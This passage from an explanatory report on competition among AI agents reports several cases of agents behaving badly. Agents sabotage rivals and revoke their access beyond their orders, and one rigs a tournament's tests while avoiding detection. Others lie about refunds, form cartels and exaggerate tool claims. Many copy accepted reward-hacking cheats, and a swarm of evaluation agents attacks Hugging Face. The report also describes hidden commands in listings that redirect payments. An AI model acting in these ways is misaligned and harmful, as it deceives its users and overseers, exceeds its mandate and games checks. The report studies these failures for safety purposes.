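The agents chose A about as often with different numbers as with the same number, but they no longer all chose it at once. This is strong evidence that similarity caused the loss, because the agents' goals and their knowledge of one another had not changed. The remedy did not always work, as Haiku and Luna kept crowding onto A even with different numbers.

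Better information can make the crowding worse. In a version with no breakdown, A could take six jobs a round and B two. In all 12 groups where Luna's agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 agents went to A, the ten that failed moved to the emptier B, and the eight that were left returned to A. Agents without the counts mostly retried A and finished sooner. Crowding does no harm when only six jobs are left, because A can take them all.

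Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a similar problem over many rounds in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. Their game comes from a puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. In one set of runs, four agents each decided whether to request one of two units of a resource. An agent gained a point if it made a request and at most two agents did so, or if it held back and more than two agents made requests. Otherwise, it lost a point. Agents saw recent request counts but could not communicate.

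Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each flipped a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson argue that agents with similar reasoning draw the same conclusion from the same history and so make the same choice. More capable models may overload the system more often because they spot the same patterns more reliably.

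The coin is a good standard for protecting the system, but the agents were told to maximise their own scores. With these payoffs, if all four independently use the same probability of making a request, the only stable probability is about 0.65, which would overload the system 57% of the time. Self-interest would therefore produce about the same result as the smaller models' without any similarity in their reasoning. Only the larger models' result needs further explanation. The runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, so they give reason to suspect that capability can worsen crowding but don't establish it.

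When three agents competed for one unit, agents told they were optimistic overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for agents told to be cautious. But caution can leave a principal with nothing for long periods. Across all the runs, a quarter of the agents seldom made requests, and their longest spell without getting anything averaged more than 70 rounds.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether diversity among agents prevents crowding depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents used very small language models, of the kind that might run inside a car or a medical device, and shared between one and six units of a resource. When there were enough units for fewer than about half of the agents, populations with diverse models that learned from experience overloaded the system more than agents that made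 requests at random. When there were more units, the diverse learners brought overload close to zero.

The random agents had an advantage because the experimenter had set their probability of making a request to match the available capacity. Among agents that learned, diversity helped under scarcity, when identical agents did worst. The experiment is therefore better evidence for randomising requests than for making every agent the same.

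Johnson also reports that, with one unit available, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents in the most successful group won 84% of the time. In this game, an agent also wins by holding back during an overload. No request can succeed in an overloaded round, so these agents must have earned most of their wins by correctly guessing when to hold back, rather than by capturing the resource at the others' expense.

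### Agents that do not know about one another

In the other experiment Anthropic published in August, three copies of a model each received an order to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. Only one version could end up running, so the orders conflicted. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

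Agents soon noticed that something kept undoing their changes. Whichever model they ran on, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They interfered with one another's programs, disguised what they were doing and, in many runs, revoked the others' access to the system. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do any of this, so the experiment links the pursuit of access to competition much more clearly than the gym case does.

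It also shows agents going beyond what their principals would probably have wanted, because someone who asks for software in a particular language has not asked an agent to lock out colleagues. In one run, Claude Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but still weighed that harm against an endless struggle that might leave the software unusable.

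How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force, and the agents then reversed this and made peace. Anthropic notes that the more capable models could also take forceful action more quickly.

The agents' ignorance of one another helps to explain how the fighting began. In many of the runs that ended well, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions, then stopped escalating, apologised, removed the harmful programs and asked a person to step in. But the experiment had no version in which agents knew about one another from the start, so it can't show how much sabotage that knowledge would have prevented. Their three orders would still have been incompatible.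 All the agents were also copies of one model, and that similarity may have contributed to the fighting.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament that the fastest version of the software would win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The two losing agents then accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set. This ended the fighting, but none of the three users had approved the agreement.

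## Competition for attention and approval

People have limited time to read adverts, campaign messages and social media posts, so when one sender gets more of that time, others usually get less. An employer who has one afternoon to fill a job faces the same limit. Computing power is easier to increase. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues' test, five agents overloaded a server with 20 units of computing power, but its owner could have bought more.

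Senders used to have to choose between volume and persuasion. An evening's work might produce one careful application or ten copies of a generic one. An AI agent can write ten careful ones in a few minutes. Senders are more likely to be read if they send more messages, and more likely to persuade the reader if they write them well. Once both take little effort, rivals do more of both, while the reader has no more time than before.

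### Job applications after ChatGPT

On the online marketplace Freelancer, people apply for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the company's records of 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they fitted the job. Galdin and Silbert used employers' clicks to infer which applications the employers had considered.

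| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications the employer considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Average score for fit | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better-fitting proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better reputation | $28 | $46 |

"Better" here means one standard deviation above the average. The last four figures in the right-hand column come from the spring and summer of 2024. Workers sent more applications and tailored them more, while spending less time on each. Employers received far more applications but considered only a few more. An application's chance of winning fell by 55%, although employers filled almost the same share of jobs as before.

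Before ChatGPT was released, a tailored proposal on the job site Freelancer was useful evidence about a worker because it took effort. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better to the job, and they were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After the release, a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with Freelancer's own AI tool, those that took less time were better tailored. Employers still gave some weight to tailoring, but much less than before.

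Because other things about the market also changed over those years, Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by building a model from the earlier data and simulating a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, because workers who can't show their ability have to compete on price, and abler workers tend to have higher costs. Real proposals still revealed something about ability in 2024, so the actual effect by then was probably smaller.

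In the simulation, workers as a group are about 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend time writing. Employers gain less than 1%, since lower wages roughly make up for weaker hires. In Tullock's raffle, if all the rivals stopped spending, they would all save money and lose nothing. On Freelancer, employers also learned something from the effort workers put into writing, and the time workers save doesn't make up for the loss of that information.

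Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports Galdin's suggestions for employers, who can receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. For more valuable jobs, employers could interview or test candidates live, or they could hire someone for the first tenth of a job as a trial. Interviews, tests and trials are harder to fake than a proposal, but they take more of the employer's time, which was already scarce.

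### More good work for the same number of places

Many graduates who want a place on an economics PhD programme first work as research assistants for a professor. They often accept much lower pay than they could earn elsewhere because they hope for a strong letter of recommendation. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models what happens when AI makes all of these assistants more productive while the number of PhD places stays fixed. More assistants can then show impressive work, so such work gives each of them a smaller chance of a place, and they can end up worse off despite achieving more.

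Suppose 100 assistants apply for 20 places, and only those with a polished research sample are considered. If 40 of them have one, each of the 40 has a one-in-two chance. If AI enables 80 to produce one, each has a one-in-four chance. The newcomers gain what the original 40 lose, but twice as many people now have to prepare a sample.

AI also makes assistants harder to judge. Wang uses the term "effort laundering" for handing in polished routine work that took little thought. A professor who cares about the reputation of their letters then has to rely more on original ideas and on work whose progress they could follow. Wang's paper is theoretical and has no data on what professors do, but a similar change happened on Freelancer, where what AI could produce on demand lost value and reputations built over time became more valuable.

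### Training a model to please an audience

Job applicants mostly used AI to write what employers already liked. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns from an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for all three tasks told the models to stay faithful to the source.

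The audience consisted of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and each character explained what it thought of them and picked one.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains a model on the message that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages. The trained models competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new examples per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

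These are El and Zou's headline results, with the model and training method behind each figure:

| Task | Gain | Rise in harm | Share of messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% more deceptive marketing (Llama, text feedback) | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% (Llama, text feedback) | 22.3% more disinformation (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 5.70% to 6.97% |
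| Social media | 7.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% more disinformation (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% to 4.79% |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of its match-ups. The harm figures are relative increases from a low starting point. The 188.6% increase is a change from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49.

The headline figures for sales and elections combine results from different training runs, which exaggerates the trade-off in sales and understates it in elections. Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales came with only 5.7% more deceptive marketing, while its 4.9-point gain in elections came with 26.2% more disinformation.

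The sales result is also fragile, because Llama's whole 14% rise comes from one of the three checks GPT-4o ran on each set of pitches. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but hardly more successful with this audience. On social media, Llama won more approval while its disinformation fell by up to 29%.

GPT-4o checked posts for disinformation only by looking for numbers that were missing from the source article. In one example, a post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the article gave at least 78. This check would have missed a false claim without a number and flagged a correct number taken from elsewhere.

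Training raised the models' success about as much or more with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive marketing and populist language still increased, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The side effects of seeking approval therefore depend partly on the audience.

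Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. El and Zou did not check whether the participants noticed false claims. One of the trained model's pitches described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not specify a material.

The word "compete" in the paper's subtitle is a little misleading, because both messages during training came from the same model and no rival responded. A company with no competitors could use the same training to sell more. The experiment shows that learning from approval can make some models less truthful. Competition matters because it gives firms a stronger reason to use such training.

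### Agents as the audience

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market where customers' AI agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors and dealt with the businesses' own agents. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. Showing them 100 search results instead of three made customers worse off, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

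The agents tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. A business's place in the search results mattered much less for the stronger models.

When customers' agents favor the first offer they receive, a restaurant gains more from answering a second sooner than from better food or lower prices. This predicts that restaurants will compete on speed, but the experiment did not show it happening because the simulated businesses could not learn from experience. A customer could weaken the incentive by telling the agent to wait for several offers before choosing.

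Some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these, but GPT-4o and two small open models were not. Hidden commands often redirected all of these three models' payments to the dishonest business.

Sellers can also influence agents without lying or hacking. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had seven models choose between two products with the same price, rating and specifications. One product's description ended with an extra sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The researchers then raised that product's price until each model chose it only half the time.

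When prices were equal, six of the cues each won at least 95% of choices, so they seemed equally strong. But their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since a product's popularity can be a sign of quality. But some cues only reworded a fact, for example by saying that nine in ten buyers keep the product rather than that one in ten returns it. Adding such a sentence costs nothing, so competing sellers would probably all do it, and most of the advantage would disappear.

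### Sellers that copy one another

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let the sellers respond to one another. They took ten real software tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram, and first tested which questions each tool could answer. A seller agent for each tool then rewrote the tool's description 19 times, in at most 300 characters. Each seller could see its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool, and was instructed only to get its own tool selected more often. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which saw only the descriptions.

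Five models played the sellers, with one model playing all ten in each market. With every model, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools could deliver. With four of the models, this did buyers little harm. In 11 of 16 markets, buyers ended up with more answers than at the start, because fuller descriptions helped them pick out the good tools. The best tool often lost customers, but mostly to other tools that worked.

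When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the seller, about half of the data types in a description were missing from the sample output the agent was shown. The agents also copied the most popular descriptions until nearly all the descriptions looked alike. Buyers then mostly chose the first tool in a randomly ordered list. Their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, hardly better than the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram questions it fell from 77% to 40%.

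The sellers had the same instruction, information and incentive whichever model they ran on, so competition alone doesn't explain why one model did much more damage. A sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned greatly reduced Gemini's false claims. This may not always be enough, because Tang and colleagues cite another experiment in which merchant agents, told to beat a rival, invented product features despite instructions to be honest.

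Buyers asked the same number of questions in every round, so the sellers as a group gained no customers from the rewriting. They would still have struggled to agree to stop, because some vendors could win customers only if descriptions stopped being reliable. These vendors owned the four of the ten tools on each site that answered almost nothing, which no buyer chose while the original descriptions were in place. The vendors of the good tools had asked only for more customers, but their own agents' copying helped take customers away from them.

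### When attention lasts

Attention becomes a general resource when the audience comes back, whereas a sales pitch that wins one sale doesn't help win the next customer. Suppose a post reaches 1,000 people, 20 of them become followers, and each follower reads half of the later posts. Over the next 100 posts, those followers provide another 1,000 readings. An agent that runs a shop's account for a year should value these later readings as much as the first 1,000, but an agent promoting a single event has little use for them.

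Popularity can also build on itself. A shop that has sold a product to over 10,000 customers can truthfully tell a shopping agent so, which helps it win more sales and make a stronger claim later. This is the kind of head start that made the first of two linked contests worth more than its own prize. A search ranking that rewards past sales works in the same way.

The prospect of returning customers can make an agent more honest. In El and Zou's experiment, no customer received the watch case, so none could find out what it was made of. Tang and colleagues' buyers started fresh with each question and saw the tools under random code names, so a useless tool could not get a bad reputation. An agent with a longer mandate has more to lose from a false claim that customers can check. It also has more reason to collect followers and to exaggerate in ways that customers are unlikely to notice.

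None of these experiments let an agent keep an audience, so they can't show whether agents would seek followers or trust without being asked. The evidence that competition makes such influence more valuable comes from Freelancer, where a better reputation came to count for as much as a $46 price cut on jobs that paid about $108 on average. Yet workers' visible records, including their reputations, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated.

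This competition is hardest on workers with no record. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied had never won a job on the site. An AI agent can write them an excellent proposal, but it can't honestly claim past customers they never had. Newcomers who plan to stay may do best to take their first few jobs at a loss to collect good reviews, which they would have no reason to do without rivals.

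## Training, selection and imitation among agents

When several models sold data tools under the same instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated far more than the others, so the difference must have come from how its developer made it. Training can make an agent greedy before any user gives it instructions. Customers can then favour greedy agents by keeping the ones that win, and agents can pick up bad habits from one another. All of this can happen without a principal asking for more money, access or influence.

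### Training for business

Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the models that lied about refunds and used supplies to control a competitor's prices in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations. Anthropic offers an explanation in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in withstanding agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

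The deception and the control of supplies then stopped, though not the price-fixing. Opus 4.8 also made much less money when it played alone:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 falling for more scams and negotiating worse. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

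Some of the gap probably comes from forgetting. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory of earlier events more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things. The gap at high effort, which is $2,184 instead of $7,945, is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the missing training.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible but hard to check. Anthropic gives no figures that separate the effect of this training from everything else that changed between the two models, and doesn't say whether the business exercises or the defensive ones were responsible. The only model it names, as an example, is Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had behaved in similar ways. The misconduct it names is dishonesty, and the claim that the same training also encouraged control over rivals is an inference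 from the fact that both behaviors stopped in the same model.

If the explanation is right, an agent can become ruthless without anyone intending it. Developers train models to resist cheating because other agents will try to cheat them, and customers whose agents lack that training lose money to fraudsters. Rivalry thus shapes agents through the precautions their developers take. Anthropic was already working on new training meant to improve the model's business ability while keeping its behaviour ethical.

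*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, predicts that such side effects will grow as developers train more agents together. If developers reward each agent for its share of a team's success, an agent gains by claiming credit or by hiding its work so that others cannot claim it. Training agents to resist exploitation may also make them more committed to their current goal and therefore harder for people to redirect. Adding a second model to catch misconduct may not help, because training favours subtler misconduct as long as misconduct earns a high reward. Apart from the vending-machine case, these are predictions.

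### The conduct returns in Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 came out twelve days after Opus 4.8, and some of the earlier misconduct returned. It planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies, and it falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training has rewarded it but avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they look for excuses. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered it, calling it "market stabilization".

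Leaving one set of exercises out of one model's training evidently did not eliminate the tactics for good. Other parts of Fable 5's training may have rewarded the same tactics, or a more capable model may have developed them without such training. Either explanation would fit what Andon Labs observed.

Fable 5's results also weaken the idea that ruthlessness simply comes with commercial skill. It earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort, and it finished last in the Arena despite forming cartels. Developers may therefore not have to accept dishonesty to give customers a capable negotiator, though Opus 4.8 suggests that the first attempt to separate the two can substantially reduce commercial performance.

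Ordinary safety tests gave little sign of the change. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair rates Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The tests may have missed the change because they had limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Mythos 5, asked to review a draft of the alignment assessment, recommended acknowledging this limitation in the automated audit. Anthropic plans to add such settings.

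### When survival depends on beating rivals

Even if training has no such side effects and agents differ only a little in how hard they compete, customers who drop the agents that do worse than others may be left with ones that compete harder than any customer would like. This can happen because an agent's survival depends on how well it does relative to the others, rather than on how well it does overall. Biologists study this kind of selection with the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*. In a small population, a strategy is stable if no single agent that departs from it ends up ahead of those that keep to it.

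Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) applied this idea to the contest formula in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*. Leininger (2019) restates their result in *Is it really Overdissipation?* The stable amount for each of n agents to spend on a prize worth V is rV/n, while self-interested agents each spend rV(n − 1)/n². In the raffle, where r is 1, these amounts are V/n and V(n − 1)/n².

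The raffle result is easy to verify. If one agent spends x and each of the others spends y, its average lead over any one of them is

V(x − y)/(x + (n − 1)y) − (x − y)

When y is V/n, this simplifies to

−(x − y)²/(V + x − y)

which is zero if the agent spends the same as the others and negative if it spends any other amount. For a prize worth $100, the figures are:

| Agents | Each spends out of self-interest | Each spends when only relative success counts | Difference |
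|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $25.00 | $6.25 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| 100 | $0.99 | $1.00 | $0.01 |

The last column also shows what each principal would have gained on average from self-interested agents. Selection eliminates all of that gain, so total spending is $100 in every row and the principals only break even.

When two agents each spend $50, their principals gain nothing on average. Either principal would rather have an agent that spent $20.71, the best reply to a rival spending $50, and would then gain $8.58 on average. But the rival's principal would gain $20.71, so anyone comparing the two agents' records would pick the rival. Agents picked this way spend more than their principals' best reply, even though nobody has misread an instruction or deliberately chosen an aggressive agent, unlike an owner who hires a pushy manager to make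 competitors back down.

The effect fades in larger groups because extra spending gets an agent ahead partly by lowering its competitors' chances, and each competitor suffers a smaller share of that harm as the group grows. The share falls from all of it with two agents to a ninety-ninth with a hundred. In Leininger's formulation, an agent that cares about its lead over the average competitor acts as if a prize of V were worth nV/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents. For a $100 prize, that is $200 with two agents and about $101 with a hundred.

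The same substitution works when the highest spender always wins, but the result is worse for the principals. Two agents shaped by selection would each spend $100 on average for a $100 prize, with some bids approaching $200, and each principal would lose $50 on average. Leininger objects to calling this overspending, because animals compete for food that would otherwise go to their rivals, so a loser loses more than its effort. But a diner who fails to get a restaurant table loses only what the agent spent trying, so the $50 is a real loss for diners.

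*The Dark Side of the Force* extends the analysis to contests that competitors can choose to enter. Competitors shaped by selection enter more often, at greater cost and for less profit than self-interested ones would. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that competitors would copy each other in the way that supposedly leads to such outcomes, since this can require them to accept results that no rational competitor would. The objection is strongest where principals lose money on average, because a customer whose agent keeps losing money may stop using agents for that purpose instead of switching to a more aggressive one.

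It is also unclear which number of agents matters in practice. Customers choose between products, and copies of one product often compete with each other. Suppose two products split the market equally and their agents meet in random pairs to compete for $100. Half of each product's contests are then between its own copies, where extra spending on both sides gains the product nothing. The same calculation now gives stable spending of $25, the same as for self-interested agents. The $50 figure applies only if each product's agents always face the other's.

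Customers can select for better agents only if they notice which agents get better results. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and hardly noticed. A developer that compares versions on a leaderboard sees the difference at once, so selection by developers before release may be stronger than selection by customers afterward.

Instructions can impose the same pressure directly. According to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's tests, the Arena instructions for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents. This gave the agents a reason to care about rank as well as money, so their attempts to control competitors are poor evidence of what an agent does when its only task is to earn a profit.

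### Copying what gets accepted

Agents can also change one another's behaviour within a single job. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. About 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass. They were forbidden to write code just to satisfy the test, and were told to stop and explain if they could not finish properly.

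Vaid found that 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of this jump came from a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Given that sentence and no teammate's work to look at, 30 of 68 agents cheated. A fairer measure of imitation comes from an experiment that varied only how many accepted cheats an agent could see:

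| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This may reflect differences in training, but not all Claude models behave this way. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

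Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them a method that passes, and the evidence supports both explanations. Adding one line to the record, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, still a large majority, although the code shown was the same. Catching a cheat does not stop it from spreading if the record still shows how it works. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated anyway.

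Warnings reduced cheating, mainly when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they could see had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no acceptance labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time otherwise.

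How long the habit of cheating lasts depends on what an agent retains from earlier work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A personal agent that keeps one long history of its errands may therefore be more likely to carry cheating from one errand to the next than an agent that starts each errand afresh.

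These agents were teammates who could not win anything from one another and had no resources to accumulate. The experiments show that a forbidden method can spread without any principal wanting it, but they leave open whether a desire for money, access or influence would also spread. All the tasks were programming tasks, and the experimenter had usually planted the first cheat.

An agent can learn much the same thing by watching its rivals. If it sees a competitor hold ten restaurant tables and cancel nine without penalty, it learns that the method works and that nobody stops it. But one diner's agent normally cannot read another's log, so it usually won't see this happen. Copying should be easier where rivals' conduct is public, as it was for the sellers that copied popular tool descriptions.

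### Do groups of agents become more ambitious?

Anderson takes the argument about spreading behaviour much further, arguing that *rogue swarms*, groups of agents that coordinate without permission, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with a large goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. Once a group exists, a member that acquires a larger goal has more reason to spread it to the rest. When developers shut groups down, deliberately or by chance, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive, and Anderson takes these to be the most ambitious.

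In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents in cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of what happened supports Anderson's account. The agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, and the group re-formed after OpenAI disrupted it without knowing it existed. Some agents also cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, much as Vaid's agents cited an earlier acceptance.

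But the group never moved beyond its narrow aim of getting the answers to its members' evaluations. Anderson acknowledges that this counts against the idea that goals grow within a group. It also undermines the inference that persistent agents will become ambitious, since this group was persistent and its aim stayed small. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to come across the group unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents willing to cheat more than it corrupted honest ones.

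This single incident is not conclusive, and its conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and was using models with weakened refusals. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important reason they deferred to the group. An agent that defers may abandon its user's task for someone else's without seeking more for itself.

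Anderson expects that as agents become more capable, those that still get stuck will be the ones with the most ambitious goals. That doesn't follow in contests over positional goods. If a hundred agents want the same restaurant table, ninety-nine will fail however capable they are, and each of them may then have a reason to look for help. A group that formed this way might have only modest goals.

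## Rules and limits that restrain the contest

If a restaurant assigns a table by lottery, the agents that miss out have no reason to try harder or look for help, because effort does not affect their chance of winning. Other remedies still let effort affect who wins, but they limit what an agent may spend or keep, let rivals agree to hold back, or exclude some agents.

### Making effort count for less

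In Tullock's formula, where r measures how much effort counts, n equal rivals for a prize worth V together spend

rV(n − 1)/n

This holds as long as r is no higher than n/(n − 1). Above that, equal rivals no longer settle on a fixed amount. With four rivals and a $100 prize, the rivals spend a total of $75 when r is 1, $37.50 when r is ½, and nothing when r is 0, because the winner is then drawn at random regardless of spending.

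A lottery has this effect only if each person gets one entry. Suppose a ticket site draws accounts at random but lets agents open as many as they like. An agent's chance of winning is then its share of the accounts, as in Tullock's raffle. If an account costs $1 to set up, each of the four agents opens about 19, and together they waste $75 as before.

The American lottery for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, shows the effect of limiting each person to one chance. Up to 2023 the government drew from employers' registrations, so a worker with five registrations had five chances. In that year's draw, US Citizenship and Immigration Services counted about 759,000 eligible registrations, of which about 409,000 were for workers who had more than one. The agency then gave each worker a single chance, tied to a passport. In the next draw, eligible registrations fell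 to about 470,000, and only 47,000 were for workers with more than one, although the $10 fee had not changed. The number of workers hardly fell, so the rule removed duplicate entries without driving people away. The agency was also investigating fraud at the time, which may explain part of the drop in registrations.

When a draw allows one entry per verified person, agents have a reason to collect verified identities. An agent that holds the documents of a family of five can enter a concert ticket draw five times, even if only one family member wants to go. It can use the same documents in every later draw, so they are a general resource.

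A lottery also picks a winner without regard to how much each person wants the prize. In the earlier example, two rivals who value a prize at $100 and $25 gain a combined $65 on average from the contest, compared with $62.50 from a coin toss. A coin toss gives a higher total than a two-way raffle only when the keener rival values the prize less than about 3.7 times as much as the other. An organiser can reduce this problem by drawing only among people who meet some standard, as when an employer interviews ten qualified applicants chosen at random.

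Platforms could also limit how much any one person receives. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests allocation caps or priority queues if the agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce things such as appointment slots, but it does not test them. A cap of one appointment a month would reduce the number of contests in which a general resource helps an agent win, though it would not make agents compete less hard for that one appointment.

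Stock exchanges can reduce the value of speed by matching orders in batches. Budish, Cramton and Shim, who documented the speed race between share and futures traders, proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. With an interval that long, a trader with the typical London lead of 10 millionths of a second benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before the cut-off, or about one time in 10,000. If several traders spot the same outdated price within one interval, they have to outbid each other, so the investor who posted that price gets a better deal.

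A booking site could collect requests for a cancelled table for an hour and then draw one at random. An agent that checks the page every 0.4 seconds would have no advantage over a person who looks once an hour. The delay would be a nuisance when someone cancels a seven o'clock booking at six.

The organiser also has to want the race to end. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* that stock exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data to the traders who race. A booking service that charges for early access to tables similarly has little reason to end the race for them.

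### Limiting what one agent may do

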